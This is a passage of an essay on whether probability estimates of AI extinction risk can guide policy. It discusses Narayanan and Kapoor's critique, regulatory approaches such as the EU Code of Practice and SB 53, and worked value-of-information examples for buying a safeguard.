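All of these rules have serious drawbacks. But the dispute over them matters less for AI than it may seem, because many published estimates are not tiny. If an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone has a 1% chance, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million. A person can reject Pascal's wager and still take a 1% chance of death very seriously. Whether anyone has good grounds for the 1% matters more than which rule is right.

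### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has an estimate reliable enough for governments to act on. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to a unique event, but they think governments have to justify restrictions to people who disagree, such as companies that would benefit from open-weight models. They think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI.

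The first way to estimate a probability is inductively, from the frequency of similar events. An insurer's estimate for a driver might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is accurate enough to set prices. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and past accidents resemble an AI catastrophe much less than drivers resemble each other. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these cases provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

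The second way is deduction from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but we can't infer from this whether people would control such an AI.

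The third way relies on the forecaster's subjective judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts.

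A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts, scored logarithmically, to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one whose only fault is never giving a probability below 1%. This assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, differences in luck would mostly cancel, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has made.

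Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also find forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects useful, because people can check them.

The best reply is that doing nothing also rests on an estimate, even if nobody states it. A government that declines to spend 1 unit on the safeguard is acting as if the chance of the accident were below 1 in 1,000, unless it has another reason to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. They also expect restrictions to increase the risk, which is a claim about probabilities and needs evidence too.

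Their test for good policies is stricter than it sounds. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard saves only 0.1 units and costs 1, so it fails the test, although it would be worth ten times its price at the top of the range. Most insurance would fail too, since it isn't worth buying if the risk is negligible. Policies that pass usually have other benefits. For example, better computer security might save a developer 0.95 units a year by preventing ordinary thefts. If it costs 1 unit a year and also prevents the accident, it is worth buying at every chance in the range.

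Disagreement among forecasters also matters only if it affects the decision. Suppose a measure is worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction is above 1 in 1,000. The middle half of the experts' estimates are all above that, even though the highest of these is 48 times the lowest. But the middle half of estimates from superforecasters, whom Narayanan and Kapoor consider more credible, run from almost zero to 1%, which leaves the decision open.

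A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that a policymaker also needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. The example so far has assumed that the safeguard prevents the accident completely. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth, it would be worth between 0.01 and 1 unit, so it would never be worth more than its price. Even an exact probability of catastrophe wouldn't show how much the safeguard reduces it.

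Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against using any particular number to justify a burdensome restriction. Their case is weaker against measures that impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, because such measures can be worthwhile across most of the range of credible estimates.

### What the rules require

The EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate systemic risks as well as model them. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and experts don't agree on what they are.

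None of the rules discussed above appears to set a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. The figures in California's SB 53 define only how much harm counts as catastrophic. Sixteen AI developers signed the Seoul commitments, and companies have since published safety frameworks that mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be hard to enforce until the regulator specifies how to estimate that probability. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, two developers with very similar models could use different methods and get 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so only the first would pass. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat a developer that reported the whole range of estimates. Requiring the top of the range to be within the limit would resemble maximin, and would reward developers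 for reporting narrow ranges.

Some treaties don't require a probability estimate. Jackson and colleagues point to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A similar ban on some uses of AI would not require estimating the chance of catastrophe, though people would still have to agree on what to ban and how to detect violations.

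### When to investigate before acting

When an estimate is a wide range, sometimes the best response is to learn more. The value of information is how much we expect it to improve a decision. EA Forum's *Value of information* explains that this depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new choice would be.

Suppose the chance of the accident over the next ten years is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the decision-maker considers the two equally likely. Buying the safeguard for the whole period costs 1 unit. If a study could immediately reveal the true chance, the decision-maker would buy the safeguard only if the chance was high. The average cost would be:

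0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The study would therefore be worth up to 0.45 units. But real studies take time, and the accident might happen before they finish. Suppose that the study costs 0.2 units, the accident is equally likely to happen at any point in the ten years, and the decision-maker can pay for the safeguard at 0.1 units a year.

| Plan | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard for ten years without a study | 1.00 |
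| Do a one-month study without the safeguard, then decide | 0.79 |
| Do a one-year study without the safeguard, then decide | 1.20 |
| Do a one-year study with the safeguard in place, then decide | 0.80 |

The one-month study is worth waiting for, but during a one-year study the expected loss from going without protection is about 0.5 units, which is more than the study saves. In that case, it is better to buy the safeguard at once and cancel it if the study shows that the chance is low. This is only possible if the safeguard is easy to reverse, which is a good reason to prefer reversible measures.

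A study that can't change the decision is worth nothing here, and one that could change it may still be worth little. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project gave only a 1% chance to the finding that would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Before that finding, someone with the same beliefs about the accident would do equally well buying the safeguard or not. Afterwards, buying would save 9 units (10 minus the price of 1), so the information is worth about 1% of 9, or 0.09 units.

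The value of information also depends on the decision rule. Someone who follows maximin and treats the whole range as possible would not pay for any of these studies, because buying the safeguard immediately costs at most 1 unit, while studying first could cost more if the chance turns out to be high. E-admissibility permits the one-month study, because it is the best of the four plans when the two chances are equally likely. It also permits buying immediately, which is best for someone who is sure that the chance is 1 in 100.
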